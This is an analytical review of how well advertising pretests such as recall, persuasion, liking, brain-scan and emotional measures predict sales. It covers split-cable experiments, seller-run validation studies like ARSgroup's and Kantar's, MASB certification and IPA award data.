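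Several of these critics had a commercial interest in other measures. Ross, like Blair, ran a testing company that favoured persuasion. In defence of recall, *Schools of Advertising Research* says that a number of proprietary and third-party studies have demonstrated its validity, but does not identify them. The count of 16 cases and the Procter & Gamble review are more specific, and the finding of Lodish and colleagues is consistent with them.

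*Awareness, Recall and Advertising Effectiveness* (McEwen, 1985) offers a better defence of recall tests. McEwen, who worked at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, accepted that researchers had found no relationship between recall and sales, but argued that recall suits some commercials and not others. People choosing a car or a pension may look for information and need to remember it, while people choosing a greeting card are more likely to act on a feeling. In studies McEwen cites, day-after recall gave emotional commercials unduly low scores because viewers could not easily put into words what they had seen, and asking viewers whether they recognised the commercial was fairer.

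If McEwen is right, a review that pools informative and emotional commercials could find no relationship even though recall works for one kind. A validation study could test this by separating the two kinds beforehand. McEwen also argued, more evasively, that sales are often the wrong measure because prices, distribution and competitors can outweigh the effect of advertising. Those factors do make sales hard to interpret, but if a poor match with sales never counts against a pretest, an advertiser who is paying for sales can't learn whether the pretest is useful.

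### Commercials for new products

Olson, in *Validation of copy*, studied only new products because he considered their commercials much easier to validate. He compared two kinds of pretest with consumer trial, meaning how many people bought the product for the first time because of the commercial. The pretests were day-after recall and the Viewer Response Profile, a questionnaire about people's reactions to a commercial. He corrected the trial figures for differences between the brands in advertising spending, promotion and price.

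A commercial's effect on sales is easier to detect when the product is new. An established brand has regular customers who will buy it regardless of its current advertising, and many of them remember its earlier advertising. If a new commercial raises sales by 2% while promotions and the weather move them by 5%, the effect is hard to find. A new product starts with no customers, so every purchase in the first weeks is a first purchase. Advertising also tends to raise sales more for new products than for established ones. Hu and colleagues note that the original analysis of the BehaviorScan experiments found this difference.

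In this design, however, each new product has its own commercial, so a researcher cannot hold the brand constant as the ARF did. Suppose one commercial introduces a painkiller that works in half the usual time and another introduces a slightly different biscuit. Viewers may respond better to the painkiller's commercial, and more of them may buy the painkiller, because it is a more attractive product. The pretest would then predict trial without measuring the quality of the advertising. Corrections for spending, promotion and price do not remove this problem.

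### Questionnaires and brain scans

Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) compared ordinary questionnaires with five newer kinds of measurement, in a project that the ARF and six companies sponsored. They showed 37 television commercials to 277 people in a laboratory. Most answered questions about liking, familiarity and intention to buy, and took a surprise test of whether they recognised scenes from the commercials. Smaller groups watched while the researchers tracked their eyes, recorded heart rate, breathing and sweating, measured the brain's electrical activity (EEG) or scanned it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Some also took a reaction-time test designed to reveal associations they might not report.

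For 26 of the 37 commercials, the researchers had an advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% increase in advertising. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 10% more advertising brings 1% more sales. The elasticities came from statistical models of past sales at five companies, not from experiments.

The researchers then used adjusted R² to estimate how much of the variation in elasticity each set of measures could explain. Adjusted R² has a maximum of 1 and penalizes added predictors. The table gives their results, and the top two values are calculated from the percentage gains they report.

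| Predictors in the model | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Which company the commercial came from | 0.31 |
| Company and questionnaire measures | 0.54 |
| Those plus reaction times | 0.58 |
| Those plus EEG | 0.52 |
| Those plus eye tracking | 0.50 |
| Those plus heart rate, breathing and sweating | 0.38 |
| Those plus fMRI | 0.86 |

The questionnaires predicted advertising success better than any other single set of measures. Once the model included them, only fMRI significantly improved its predictions. The improvement came from measuring activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in anticipating rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that brain scans can substantially improve predictions of advertising success, and that their results support decades of research showing that purchase intention is a good predictor.

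Neither conclusion is secure, because the models estimate very many coefficients for a sample of 26 commercials. The model that includes fMRI has 19, only seven fewer than the number of commercials. The researchers did not hold back any commercials to test the fitted model's predictions, so the table shows how well the measures account for elasticities that were already known. They chose the brain regions in advance on theoretical grounds, which limits the risk of chance findings. But the fMRI result falls just short of significance at the 5% level after a correction for testing five sets of measures.

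The coefficients for the questionnaires are stranger than the overall fit suggests. In the model, the effect of the change in purchase intention, a persuasion score, can differ by company. In the version with fMRI, commercials that raised purchase intention more had significantly higher elasticities at two companies and significantly lower ones at a third. Commercials that people recognised more easily had lower elasticities, other things being equal, and liking made no significant difference. To use this model before a launch, an advertiser would have needed to know whether a higher persuasion score went with higher or lower elasticity at that company.

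The outcome measure was also weak. The researchers estimated 21 of the elasticities themselves, and only 10 of those were significant at the 5% level. They replaced four negative estimates with zero. One company supplied the other five elasticities without explaining how it had calculated them. All the commercials had already run nationally, so this was not strictly a pretest, and some participants may have been reacting to advertisements they had seen at home.

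Venkatraman and colleagues recognised that models of past sales can credit advertising with sales that had other causes. For example, companies often advertise more when they expect to sell more. They weren't very concerned, because their elasticities were in line with earlier research. Those that were positive and significant averaged 0.14. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) has since undermined that reassurance. It collected 538 published elasticities and corrected them for flawed models and for the tendency to publish large effects. The average long-term elasticity fell to 0.03, less than a fifth of earlier estimates, and the average short-term elasticity fell to 0.0008. Venkatraman and colleagues' estimates may agree with earlier research only because they share its errors.

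If every elasticity were five times too high, the commercials would keep their order, and the comparison with pretest scores could still be useful. The comparison becomes less reliable if the errors differ from one commercial to the next, which is likely when five companies supply different data for five different models.

### Expert principles against copy tests

Judging the advertisement itself might work better than relying on questionnaires. Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, using 96 pairs of print advertisements, each pair for the same product and brand. They trained 17 novices for about an hour to rate how well an advertisement followed 195 principles, such as not mixing rational and emotional appeals. The advertisement rated higher by a panel of five was the more effective one in 74.5% of pairs. Copy tests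 were right 57% of the time. People with experience in advertising were right 55% of the time, although they had expected to be right 85% of the time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the principles. The 74.5% comes from combining the ratings of five people, while a single rater was right in only 61% of cases. Combining the experienced judges' judgments raised their accuracy to 63.9%. The 57% for copy tests is an average of three procedures. The most accurate one, in which each participant rated only one advertisement from a pair, was right in 62.2% of pairs.

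These copy tests were also not much like the ones that advertisers buy. Armstrong and colleagues recruited participants online, paid them ten cents per pair, and showed them advertisements published between 1981 and 2002. Participants had to imagine that they were shopping for the product at the time.

The larger difficulty is that effectiveness was judged by day-after recall, not sales. The copy test asked people how likely they were to buy, but Armstrong and colleagues marked it wrong if people remembered the other advertisement better, so even a test that predicted sales perfectly could fail.

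Armstrong and colleagues tried to allow for this limitation. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.52 between recall and intention to buy. From this, they calculated that even a perfect predictor of persuasion would pick the better-remembered advertisement only about 76% of the time. By that reasoning, their principles performed within two percentage points of a perfect predictor. More likely, many of the principles make an advertisement easier to remember, whether or not it persuades anyone. The test also slightly favored the principles, because Armstrong and a colleague had previously checked them against advertisements from the same series of books and dropped one minor principle that did not fit.

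*Predicting what?*, a commentary on the study, discusses the objection that recall has a low correlation with sales, but still calls the result "a major advance" in the knowledge of persuasive advertising. That may be true for recall of print advertisements. But an advertiser who wants to know whether the principles predict sales better than a good pretest still needs a study that measures sales.

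### Winners, losers and the average advertisement

According to WARC, a marketing information service, Rachel Kennedy of the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre in Australia, told a Sydney conference that there was no consistent evidence that traditional pretests reliably predict sales. Kennedy said some techniques were better than others. Some were good at identifying the best and worst advertisements but poor at separating those in between, where most advertisements fall. Kennedy also warned that there were few peer-reviewed studies of the newer, non-traditional methods.

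Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with sales effects, about as good as the best company in the ARF's study of attention measures, and that both again follow bell curves. If one advertisement scores two standard deviations above average and another two below, the higher scorer will sell more 85% of the time. This falls to 70% if they score one above and one below, and to 55% if their scores are only half a standard deviation apart. The test is as accurate for average advertisements as for extreme ones, but a smaller gap in scores means a smaller expected difference in sales.

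When a company pretests two finished commercials for the same brand, from the same agency and with the same message, their scores will often be close. The company is then paying for a way to choose between them that is little better than chance. The same test might still give useful warning about a commercial that scores far below everything else the company has made.

Kennedy made one firm exception, advising marketers always to pretest advertisements that are meant to be funny, because they are "notoriously bad" at judging whether other people will laugh. Testing a joke is much easier than forecasting sales, because the advertiser wants to know whether the audience laughs and a pretest can observe that directly.

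## Validation by test sellers and the record of award entries

Companies that sell pretests report much stronger results than outside researchers do. ARSgroup, the firm that holds a raffle before and after a television programme, reports a correlation of 0.72 between its persuasion scores and later changes in market share. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, a test with that correlation picks the better of two random advertisements 76% of the time. The best company in the ARF's study of attention measures would pick the better one 61% of the time.

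### ARS persuasion scores and market share

MSW Research now sells the test as CCPersuasion. Findley, Johnson and colleagues (2020) describe the same basic procedure in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of TV's Brand-Building Power*. The score is the rise in the percentage of people who choose the advertised brand as a prize. MSW may adjust the score for the brand's market share and for how often people in that category change their choice anyway.

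In *Better Practices in Advertising Can Change a Cost of Doing Business*, Blair and Kuse (2004) compared the scores of 332 commercials with changes in market share from the four weeks before each aired to the four weeks after. Both worked for ARSgroup, but the market figures came from outside firms such as Nielsen.

| ARS score | Commercials | Brand held or gained share | Gained at least one point | Average change in share (points) |
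|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 29 | 100% | 94% | +5.4 |
| 9 to 11.9 | 31 | 100% | 72% | +2.2 |
| 7 to 8.9 | 35 | 100% | 56% | +1.6 |
| 4 to 6.9 | 86 | 80% | 33% | +0.8 |
| 3 to 3.9 | 37 | 80% | 26% | +0.5 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 49 | 53% | 6% | 0.0 |
| Under 2 | 65 | 47% | 2% | −0.2 |

The correlation was 0.71 over four weeks and 0.72 over a quarter. Kuse (2010), in *Marketing Science Future*, also reported a correlation of 0.72 for 379 cases from 33 advertisers in seven countries.

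Much of this relationship comes from the highest scores. The 29 commercials that scored 12 or more are 9% of the cases but account for about 70% of the variation between the average results in the table. ARSgroup pools new and established brands, and a new brand has more room to gain both in the test and in the shops. Most commercials score below 12, and about half of the 10,000 that ARSgroup had tested most recently scored between 2 and 7, where the average change in share was less than one point.

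Within that range, scores also vary by chance. Kuse lists commercials that the firm tested twice, including one that scored 7.6 the first time and 0.8 the second. Gaps that large were rare, and overall the scores varied no more than random sampling would produce. But given the sampling errors Kuse reports, two commercials must typically differ by about 3 points for the difference to be significant at the 90% level.

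The score also depends heavily on things other than the commercial. Blair (2008), in *Measuring the Impact of TV Advertising*, attributes 51% of the variation in scores to the market, meaning buyers' loyalty, the number of competing brands and the brand's size. The brand's basic selling proposition accounts for another 19%, while the commercial's content and how well it communicates account for only 8%. In a category where people switch brands easily, both test choices and market shares will tend to move more. The correlation could therefore be as high as 0.72 even if the score were a poor way to choose between two commercials for the same brand.

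Blair also compares the ARS score with a rival firm's persuasion score. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.8 across commercials, but when used to compare commercials for the same brand, they gave the same result only 29% of the time. Guessing would produce roughly that rate of agreement if each result could be "better", "worse" or "no different". Blair took the disagreement as a sign of the ARS score's greater precision. Even if that is right, the comparison shows that two tests can agree well across brands and still give conflicting results when an advertiser is choosing which commercial to air.

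The best evidence that the ARS score can make this choice comes from seven split-cable experiments in the 1980s that compared different commercials. According to Kuse, the score was right in all seven, which would happen less than 1% of the time by random guessing. Blair reports that recall was right in only two of seven such experiments. However, seven experiments is a small sample, and ARSgroup compiled the results itself.

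### Airtime, missing cases and rough commercials

A good score might also lead a company to spend more on a commercial, as ARSgroup advises, and the extra spending could then raise market share. In 62 cases with airtime data, Blair and Kuse report that airtime alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in share, compared with 0.70 for the persuasion score and 0.75 for both together. Extra airtime therefore can't explain most of the relationship. But a company that expects a success may also negotiate more shop displays or run more promotions, which the comparison doesn't cover.

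ARSgroup and its successors also cite a higher correlation, about 0.90, from market-mix models, which use statistical analysis of past sales to estimate how much advertising, prices, promotions and other factors each contributed. Kuse reports it for 112 cases and Findley and colleagues for 231 campaigns. The predictor combines the persuasion score with airtime and an allowance for the commercial wearing out as people see it repeatedly. Blair says airtime alone had a correlation of 0.40 with the modelled sales, so the score seems to add a great deal. The outcome is still a model's estimate, though, not an experimental result.

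Two groups of commercials are missing from the 332. The first is commercials that never aired, many probably because they scored badly. Of all the commercials ARSgroup had recently tested, 28% scored below 2, compared with 20% of the 332. Having fewer low scorers usually weakens a correlation, so the ARS score probably looks slightly worse than it is.

The other group could have the opposite effect. ARSgroup's database held some kind of market result for more than 2,000 commercials that aired as tested. Many of these came from other sorts of data, such as new-product surveys, and would not have fitted the analysis. But a seller that decides which cases fit can leave out failures, deliberately or not. Kuse says the company's full validation report has an appendix with its data and inclusion rules. Findley and colleagues cite a 2016 edition that MSW supplies on request.

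Blair also replies to Lodish and colleagues, who found no strong relationship between standard pretest scores and sales. She says their finding about the ARS score rested on 17 cases, and in at least 11 of these the score came from a rough version of the commercial rather than the one that aired. This is a serious objection, because 17 cases are few even without the mismatch. But it also limits what ARSgroup can claim. Blair notes that advertisers usually test a rough version and seldom test the revised one, so evidence from finished commercials doesn't directly support how most of them use pretests.

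### Who validates the sellers

Blair wrote the 2008 document for the Marketing Accountability Standards Board (MASB), an American body that sets standards for measuring marketing. The document compares five firms' tests against ten criteria, such as predictive accuracy and openness to independent audit. It concludes that one test, the "exemplar", passes and deserves to become a standard. It doesn't name any of the firms, but the exemplar was the ARS score.

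MASB's *An Appreciation*, a tribute to Blair, describes her as the founding president of both ARSgroup and MASB. The 2008 document discloses that the exemplar's owner had changed its management, but not that Blair had led it. Kuse named the test two years later, after readers asked MASB to name it. He had been executive vice president of ARSgroup and was by then a charter director of MASB. After Blair's death in 2018, Daily Research News Online reported that her patents on measuring brand preference and planning advertising were still under licence.

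Findley and colleagues have similar ties, which their article discloses. Findley is MASB's executive director and formerly worked for ARSgroup and MSW. Of the three colleagues, one works for MSW, another works for Disney's advertising sales division, and the third, David Stewart, chairs MASB. All four conclude that television advertising remains effective and that advertisers should give more airtime to commercials with high persuasion scores.

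The figures may still be right. Sellers do most of the validation because few outsiders have both pretest scores and sales results. The 2008 document went through six revisions, and the board that approved it included professors from UCLA and Columbia. However, MASB compared the exemplar with its rivals unevenly. It requested and received the latest results from the exemplar's owner, but for rivals it relied on publications, websites and whatever the firms sent, and it marked them "unknown" on many criteria.

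Kuse also cites outside audits of the ARS score by Stewart and David Furse in the 1980s, by John Philip Jones in the 1990s, and by MASB. An advertiser should not treat these as three independent confirmations, because Stewart later chaired MASB, Jones wrote with Blair in defence of the score, and Blair presented MASB's review.

MASB now also certifies other companies' tests. MASB's *Marketing Metric Certification* calls this "the only independent certification" of marketing metrics. MASB includes the service in its membership and opens the full catalogue only to members. The public list shows what MASB has certified and when, but not whether any test has failed. In *Marketing Metric Certification*, a presentation to MASB, Ebben (2025) described MASB's strategy as persuading sellers to undergo the audit. MASB therefore has a reason not to be too strict, because it needs sellers to come forward.

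### Kantar, Ipsos and System1

Kantar's Link test produces a score called Short-term Sales Likelihood. In *Can ad testing really predict sales impact?*, Southgate (2022) reports on behalf of Kantar two checks of this score. In the older check, sales rose in the eight weeks after launch for 76% of advertisements scoring in the top third of Kantar's database, compared with 28% of those in the bottom third. If a marketer takes one advertisement from each group and sales rise for only one of them, that advertisement will be the high scorer 89% of the time. This comparison leaves out the middle third, where choosing is hardest.

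The newer check covers 970 cases in 27 markets and uses sales estimates from models. High-scoring advertisements typically generated 33% more sales than average ones, and low-scoring advertisements 27% fewer. Southgate appears to count only the sales that the advertising caused. If an average advertisement raises a brand's sales by 2%, a high scorer would raise them by about 2.7% and a low scorer by about 1.5%. That difference could be worth a lot to a large brand. But Southgate publishes neither a correlation nor the data, and averages don't show how often a low scorer outsells a high one.

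The 970 cases came from clients who had asked Kantar to check their own test results against sales. Kantar's database holds more than 230,000 advertisements, so these clients are a small group and may differ from the rest. For instance, companies that commission such checks may be better at acting on pretest results.

Kantar responds to doubts about its independence by saying that MASB has verified Link's predictive validity. In MASB's *MMAP Metric Catalog Enhancements* (2019), a Kantar executive says that the audit "rigorously evaluated" Link against the ten criteria. But MASB certified Link in February 2017, more than five years before Kantar published the analysis of 970 cases, so the certification can't cover that analysis.

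Ipsos, another large research company, also favours market-mix models. *Pre-testing and Sales Validation*, an article by Brandt and Biteau for WARC's subscribers, explains how to validate pretests with them. Such a model is meant to separate the advertisement's effect on sales from that of a price cut or a competitor's campaign, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. But errors in the model can make a pretest look more or less accurate than it is.

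System1 scores advertisements mainly on the emotions they produce. Its "star" rating forecasts long-term brand growth, and its "spike" rating forecasts short-term sales. MiniMBA's *Pre-testing ads is not divisive, it's a no-brainer*, a column by Mark Ritson, describes how the British broadcaster Sky checked these forecasts. Sky had more than four years of its own estimates of what each advertisement achieved. It asked System1 to rate all of those advertisements and compared the ratings with its estimates. Ritson reports a "near-perfect correlation" after Sky multiplied each rating by the amount it spent airing the advertisement.

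One strength of this test is that the buyer, Sky, ran it. Sky was sceptical, had its own sales estimates, and would have wasted money by fooling itself. It now pretests about 400 commercials a year. But multiplying by spending can make almost any score seem to predict sales, because a campaign with ten times the spending will usually sell more.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that sales equal spending multiplied by the advertisement's quality. On a logarithmic scale, spending has a standard deviation of 1 and quality has one of 0.3. Now take a worthless score that also has a standard deviation of 0.3 but is unrelated to quality or spending. After multiplication by spending, its correlation with sales on the same scale is

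1² / (1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92.

Ritson doesn't give Sky's correlation for spending alone, so a reader can't tell how much System1's ratings added. Blair reports that correlation for the ARS score. Ritson also doesn't report the number of advertisements or the exact correlation.

### Award entries

The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), which represents British advertising agencies, gives awards to campaigns that can demonstrate business results. The consultant Peter Field set up a databank of the entries in 1996, according to WARC's *Peter Field*. The Irish Times' *How best to balance the long and the short of marketing* (2023), an advertising feature, puts its size at more than 1,500 case studies of award winners. Unlike the sellers' studies, the databank includes campaigns that nobody pretested, so researchers can use it to compare advertisers who test with those who don't.

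Field and Les Binet made that comparison in their 2013 book *The Long and the Short of It*. *Pre-testing Has Transformed Marketing Effectiveness* (2024), a partial repost of a later article by Field, reports that pretested campaigns sold more in the short term, but untested ones "dramatically outsold" them afterwards. Field's explanation was that untested campaigns were more often emotional, and that emotional advertising takes longer to have its full effect.

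An undated analysis on WARC also favoured untested campaigns, though less strongly. It used 124 recent entries that stated whether the campaign had been pretested. Of the untested campaigns, 21% achieved the highest category of profit growth, compared with 13% of the pretested ones. With so few entries, chance could easily produce this gap, which falls well short of statistical significance no matter how the 124 were split between the two groups. According to the analysis, most of the pretested campaigns with good profit growth seemed to owe it to tracking, the surveys that follow a campaign after launch.

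In April 2024 Field firmly supported pretests in a Marketing Week article, *Ritson is right, pre-testing has transformed marketing effectiveness*. System1's *A World Without Pre-Testing* quotes his finding that "pre-tested campaigns pull ahead of others" to sell System1's own test. Screenvoice's *Award-winning campaigns are more likely to use quantitative pre-testing* (2024) gives figures from the databank for 1998 to 2022. In the table, pricing power means a brand's ability to charge more without losing customers.

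| Share of campaigns | Pretested | Not pretested |
|---|---|---|
| Very large growth in market share | 30–33% throughout | Fell from 39% to 26% |
| Very large growth in pricing power | Rose from 4% to 10% | Fell from 9% to 4% |
| Emotional | Rose from 33% to 60% | Rose from 42% to 53% |

Field attributes the change to better tests, which no longer penalise emotional advertising. The pricing figures and the rise in emotional campaigns fit this account. The market-share figures fit it less well, because pretested campaigns did no better at the end of the period than at the start. They moved ahead only because untested campaigns got worse. Pretests may have protected their users from a general decline, or well-run companies may have increasingly adopted pretests, leaving weaker ones in the untested group.

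The databank isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because companies choose whether to test. A company that pays for a pretest may also have a larger budget, a better product or a more careful marketing department. Any of these could help it grow even if it ignored the test result.

Award entries create a further problem, since agencies rarely enter a campaign that failed. Suppose pretests halve the number of flops and have no effect on the number of great successes. That would be valuable to advertisers, but a databank of successes would show no benefit. It also wouldn't show the harm done by a test that wrongly rejects brilliant campaigns, because a rejected campaign can't win an award. The WARC analysis acknowledges that few campaigns that fail a pretest ever run.

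Screenvoice reports that 51% of winners used quantitative pretests, compared with just over 40% of all entrants. This might be because tested campaigns work better, but testing may also help agencies write more convincing entries, since entrants can include their pretest results in the case they submit.

Sellers of newer tests often agree that the older ones worked badly. Cramphorn, writing for the testing firm add+impact in *Can Pre-Testing Improve Campaign Decisions?*, says that past pretests had added "not much" to decisions. These sellers also have an interest in saying so, because a firm with a new method gains when advertisers lose faith in the old ones. Blair similarly collects unfavorable judgments of recall and liking, measures that competed with the ARS score.

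In 2009 System1, then called Brainjuicer, checked its emotional measure, one of the newer tests, against IPA cases whose long-term results were already known. Field discloses that he took part. The databank and System1 have since supplied data for a joint study of more than 4,000 advertisements, which the IPA (2024) featured at its effectiveness conference. Field describes the 2009 check as blind, which is a useful safeguard if it means that nobody scoring the advertisements knew how well each campaign had done. But since the cases came from award entries, the check could show only whether the measure separates larger successes from smaller ones, not whether it can identify failures, which advertisers also need to know.

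## What the advertising industry did about weak validation

The clearest attempt to raise the standard of pretests came in 1982, when the ARF was still planning its experiment. Twenty-one large agencies, including J. Walter Thompson, Ogilvy & Mather and Young & Rubicam, published the PACT (Positioning Advertising Copy Testing) principles. According to Bruner and King's *Assessing Progress In Advertising-Related Scale Development & Usage*, the agencies thought that testers relied too heavily on single questions and had not validated their measures. In the same year, Furse and Stewart complained in *Standards for Advertising Copytesting* that expensive pretests "frequently offer little or no evidence of validity or reliability".

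### What PACT required

Under PACT, a test should measure what matters to the advertisement's objectives, and everyone involved should agree beforehand how they will use the results. The test should include several measurements and be based on a model of how people receive, understand and respond to a message. The tester should consider whether people need to see the advertisement more than once, compare only advertisements at the same stage of production, keep the surrounding material from biasing the answers, and define the sample properly. Under the ninth and last principle, the tester should provide evidence that the test is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid.

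A buyer can check most of these principles by reading a description of the test. The ninth requires evidence, but the list sets no minimum for how much. *The History of Copytesting* notes that the principles "did not dictate specific methodology", which probably helped 21 competing agencies to agree on them. It also made the ninth easy to satisfy. Pechmann and Andrews judged that the Federal Trade Commission's tests for misleading advertisements seemed to meet all nine principles, plus a tenth of their own that calls for a control group or a measurement beforehand. Their evidence of validity was that the questions run from general to specific, so researchers can check a person's answers against each other. That may be enough for a test of what message people take from an advertisement, but a test meant to predict sales could pass in the same way without anyone looking at sales.

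Nobody appears to have enforced PACT. None of these accounts mentions an inspector, a penalty or a list of tests that failed, and MASB's later certification is voluntary. Tests in deception cases get more scrutiny because they are legal evidence and the other side has reason to look for faults. Pechmann and Andrews list what such a test needs, including the right population, a representative sample and accurate reporting. In the anti-drug campaign, however, some of those involved thought they could fix an advertisement that had tested badly and air it without retesting it.

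Bruner and King looked for signs of progress in academic research. In six marketing journals, they found 96 uses of scales that combine several questions during the 1980s, 82 of them in the second half of the decade. The scales' average internal consistency, or how well the questions agree with one another, rose from 0.74 to 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. But they found little evidence that researchers had even tried to demonstrate validity. These are academic scales, not the tests that companies sell, and PACT may not have caused the increase. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an extra question takes a few seconds of interview time, while a check against sales requires sales data.

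### From recall to brain waves

Advertisers first tested advertisements by measuring behaviour. Before 1920, more than a third of general magazine advertisements carried a coupon to send in, often for a free sample, and advertisers counted the replies. *The History of Copytesting* explains why they lost faith in these counts. The maker of Ipana toothpaste found that most of its coupons came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used the product. Researchers then began asking people for their opinions of advertisements, and later tested recognition and recall. A well-known ARF study of 1955 favoured recall over recognition as a measure of the impressions people retained, not of what they bought.

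Day-after recall became a standard measure once Procter & Gamble adopted it, and most attempts to compare it with sales came later. Gallup & Robinson made one of the earlier attempts, which Van Pelt says it finished in the early 1960s, about a decade after commercial testing began. The company found that changes in its recall and persuasion scores were associated with changes in purchases, though it could not control for prices or promotions.

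Some histories make the evidence against recall look more independent than it is. *Copy Testing* states that validation work from the 1970s to the 1990s found no link between recall and sales, and cites five papers. Blair, whose firm sold the rival persuasion score, wrote or co-wrote all five. The same entry does cite Lodish and colleagues separately, and in 2003 Ipsos, the leading seller of recall tests, also conceded the point. Its paper *Copy Testing Under the Gun?* answers the charge that recall doesn't relate to sales effects with "Quite frankly, this is true", and adds that no other single measure predicts them either. Ipsos kept selling recall tests on the grounds that an advertisement can't work if nobody notices it or knows which brand it is for. That is a reasonable argument for requiring a minimum recall score, but not for choosing the advertisement with the higher score.

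Persuasion tests, too, were sold before they were validated. Schwerin offered the before-and-after test from the early 1950s, and Procter & Gamble's approval again made it the industry standard in the 1970s and 1980s. The seven split-cable experiments that best support the ARS version date from the 1980s, though Procter & Gamble may have had private evidence earlier.

Liking is the main case where a public validation study led the industry to adopt a measure. After the ARF reported its results, Gallup & Robinson included liking in a new test called InTeleTest. The ARF's evidence came from five pairs of commercials, and later studies weakened it. Gallup & Robinson's own pilot also suggested that liking might add little to the test. Across respondents to eight commercials, liking correlated at 0.66 with the overall brand rating, which the test already included, and at only 0.13 with recall.

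Physiological measures are older than recall and persuasion scores. In the early 1930s two New York University researchers, Darrell Lucas and James Weinland, connected students to a lie detector and showed them printed advertisements. Interest revived in the 1990s with better ways of recording brain activity. Venkatraman and colleagues did not publish their comparison, which used 26 estimates of sales response, until 2015.

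In *New tests for new times*, Smith, who runs the research firm Communicus, doubts that these measures could predict sales even in principle. Smith argues that a reaction to an advertisement lasts about three seconds before a memory replaces it, and that purchases depend on what people remember much later. If so, a brain recording might accurately measure something that hardly affects sales. This argument is based on psychology and, like the measures themselves, needs sales data to support it. Smith also describes how firms changed their tests for reasons unrelated to validity. Early tests placed the commercial in a programme and questioned people a day or more later. Firms replaced the programme with a reel of advertisements and dropped the later interview, largely to save time and money.

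Buyers differed in whether they adopted emotional measures before or after seeing them validated. Ipsos was already calling the measures the "latest fad" in 2003, six years before System1 checked its version against award entries. Sky compared System1's ratings with its own sales estimates before it became a regular customer. That comparison was flawed, but few buyers seem to have made any check.

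By the early 2000s, many sellers had stopped looking for a single best measure and recommended using several. Young writes in *Researcher as teacher* that each theory of advertising "is probably right to some degree" and that the real problem may be interpretation. Young's firm, Ameritest, sells a test that combines attention, brand recognition and motivation. Combining measures can help if each captures something different. But a combination needs its own validation, and a longer list of scores gives a manager more chances to find one that supports a favourite advertisement. PACT's rule about agreeing in advance how results will be used was meant to prevent this.

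### Why advertisers kept testing

Pretesting remained common despite doubts about its validity. *Pretesting TV Commercials* (King, 1993) reports a survey of the 200 largest agencies and 200 largest advertisers in the United States, about half of which replied. Only 18% of the agency researchers and 19% of the advertising executives said their agencies did not pretest television commercials. The most notable change over the previous decade was the spread of qualitative methods such as focus groups, which *Schools of Advertising Research* considers too unreliable for judging a finished advertisement. More recently, Screenvoice reports that 51% of winners of the IPA's effectiveness awards had used quantitative pretests. The two surveys cover different groups, so they don't show a decline.

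One reason is financial. Suppose one of two finished commercials would earn an advertiser £500,000 more than the other, and a pretest picks it 56% of the time. Using the test instead of tossing a coin would earn the advertiser an extra £30,000 on average (6% of £500,000). At £10,000, the test is worth buying even though it is wrong almost half the time. Sky's Ben Case argues similarly in MiniMBA that thousands spent on pretests improve the return on millions spent on airtime. The calculation depends on the test being more accurate than a coin toss, and for many measures nobody has established that it is.

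The alternative to a test is usually someone's judgement, which isn't very accurate either. People with advertising experience were right 55% of the time in the study by Armstrong and colleagues. In *The best and wurst of pre-testing*, Tindall describes showing one campaign to marketers and to ordinary consumers. The marketers spotted the brand earlier, and their emotions changed twice as often. Tindall works for System1 and tested only one campaign, but people who make advertisements plausibly do watch them differently.

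Other reasons have little to do with accuracy. As Haley and Baldinger point out, a brand manager who runs the lower-scoring commercial is open to "second-guessing from top management" if sales then fall. A manager who runs the higher-scoring one can cite the research. The score offers this protection as long as senior managers accept it, whether or not it predicts anything. The manager therefore has little reason to pay for validation, since the protection is already in place and a bad result would remove it.

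Companies also use pretests to settle internal arguments. On Campaign's podcast *Is pre-testing a 'no-brainer'?*, Martin Beverley, a former chief strategy officer at the agency Adam & Eve/DDB, said the "unofficial reason" pretests are popular is that clients work in complex organisations with many stakeholders. Sky had six ideas for a 2023 Christmas advertisement, each with supporters inside the company. After System1 tested rough animated versions, Sky immediately dropped five and began work on the winner within days. Choosing an idea at random would have been just as quick, but the supporters of the other five would not have accepted the result.

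Past scores also make it hard to change tests. A score of 6 means little until a company can compare it with the scores of earlier commercials, and a new measure makes those comparisons useless. Van Pelt gives continuity with past scores, along with users' acceptance, as the main reason to keep an existing method.

Buyers who wanted to switch suppliers would have had trouble choosing. Feldwick's *A brief guided tour through the copy-testing jungle* describes rival suppliers promoting their methods with "a bewildering degree of conviction". Feldwick suggests that if an advertiser objects that they can't all be right, the agency may well reply that none of them are.

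Keeping a weak test can do more harm than occasionally picking the wrong advertisement. Test firms also advise clients on how to improve an advertisement, and Smith warns that following all of this advice produces an advertisement that scores better when the firm retests it. If the score doesn't predict sales, the changes may achieve nothing. Tindall, who defends pretests, also warns against trying to "pass a test", and tells advertisers to set their objectives first and decide which low scores they can accept. PACT recommended something similar in 1982.

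Mark Ritson defends pretesting in MiniMBA by arguing that such criticisms are out of date. He describes the old pretest as a crude storyboard acted out for a small group, and calls it close to pointless. But most of the tests that disappointed in split-cable studies were not like that. The ARF showed finished commercials to at least 12,000 people. Better animation and online panels may well have improved pretests of rough advertisements, but that doesn't resolve the doubts about recall and persuasion scores for finished ones.

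### Measurement after launch

An advertiser who can't forecast the effect of an advertisement can measure it once it runs. Tracking surveys are the oldest common way to do this for television advertisements, but many of them ask what viewers remember. Millward Brown's system, introduced in Britain in 1972, measured whether people connected the advertisement with the brand. It avoided the artificial setting of a pretest, but the link between its results and sales was still uncertain.

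Split-cable experiments measured sales directly, but *The History of Copytesting* says they were too slow and expensive for most purposes and suitable only for packaged goods. Online advertising made experiments much cheaper. A company can randomly choose who sees an advertisement and compare how many people in each group visit its website or buy something. *Schools of Advertising Research* says these experiments can compare only a limited number of variables and reveal little about the great majority who neither click nor buy.

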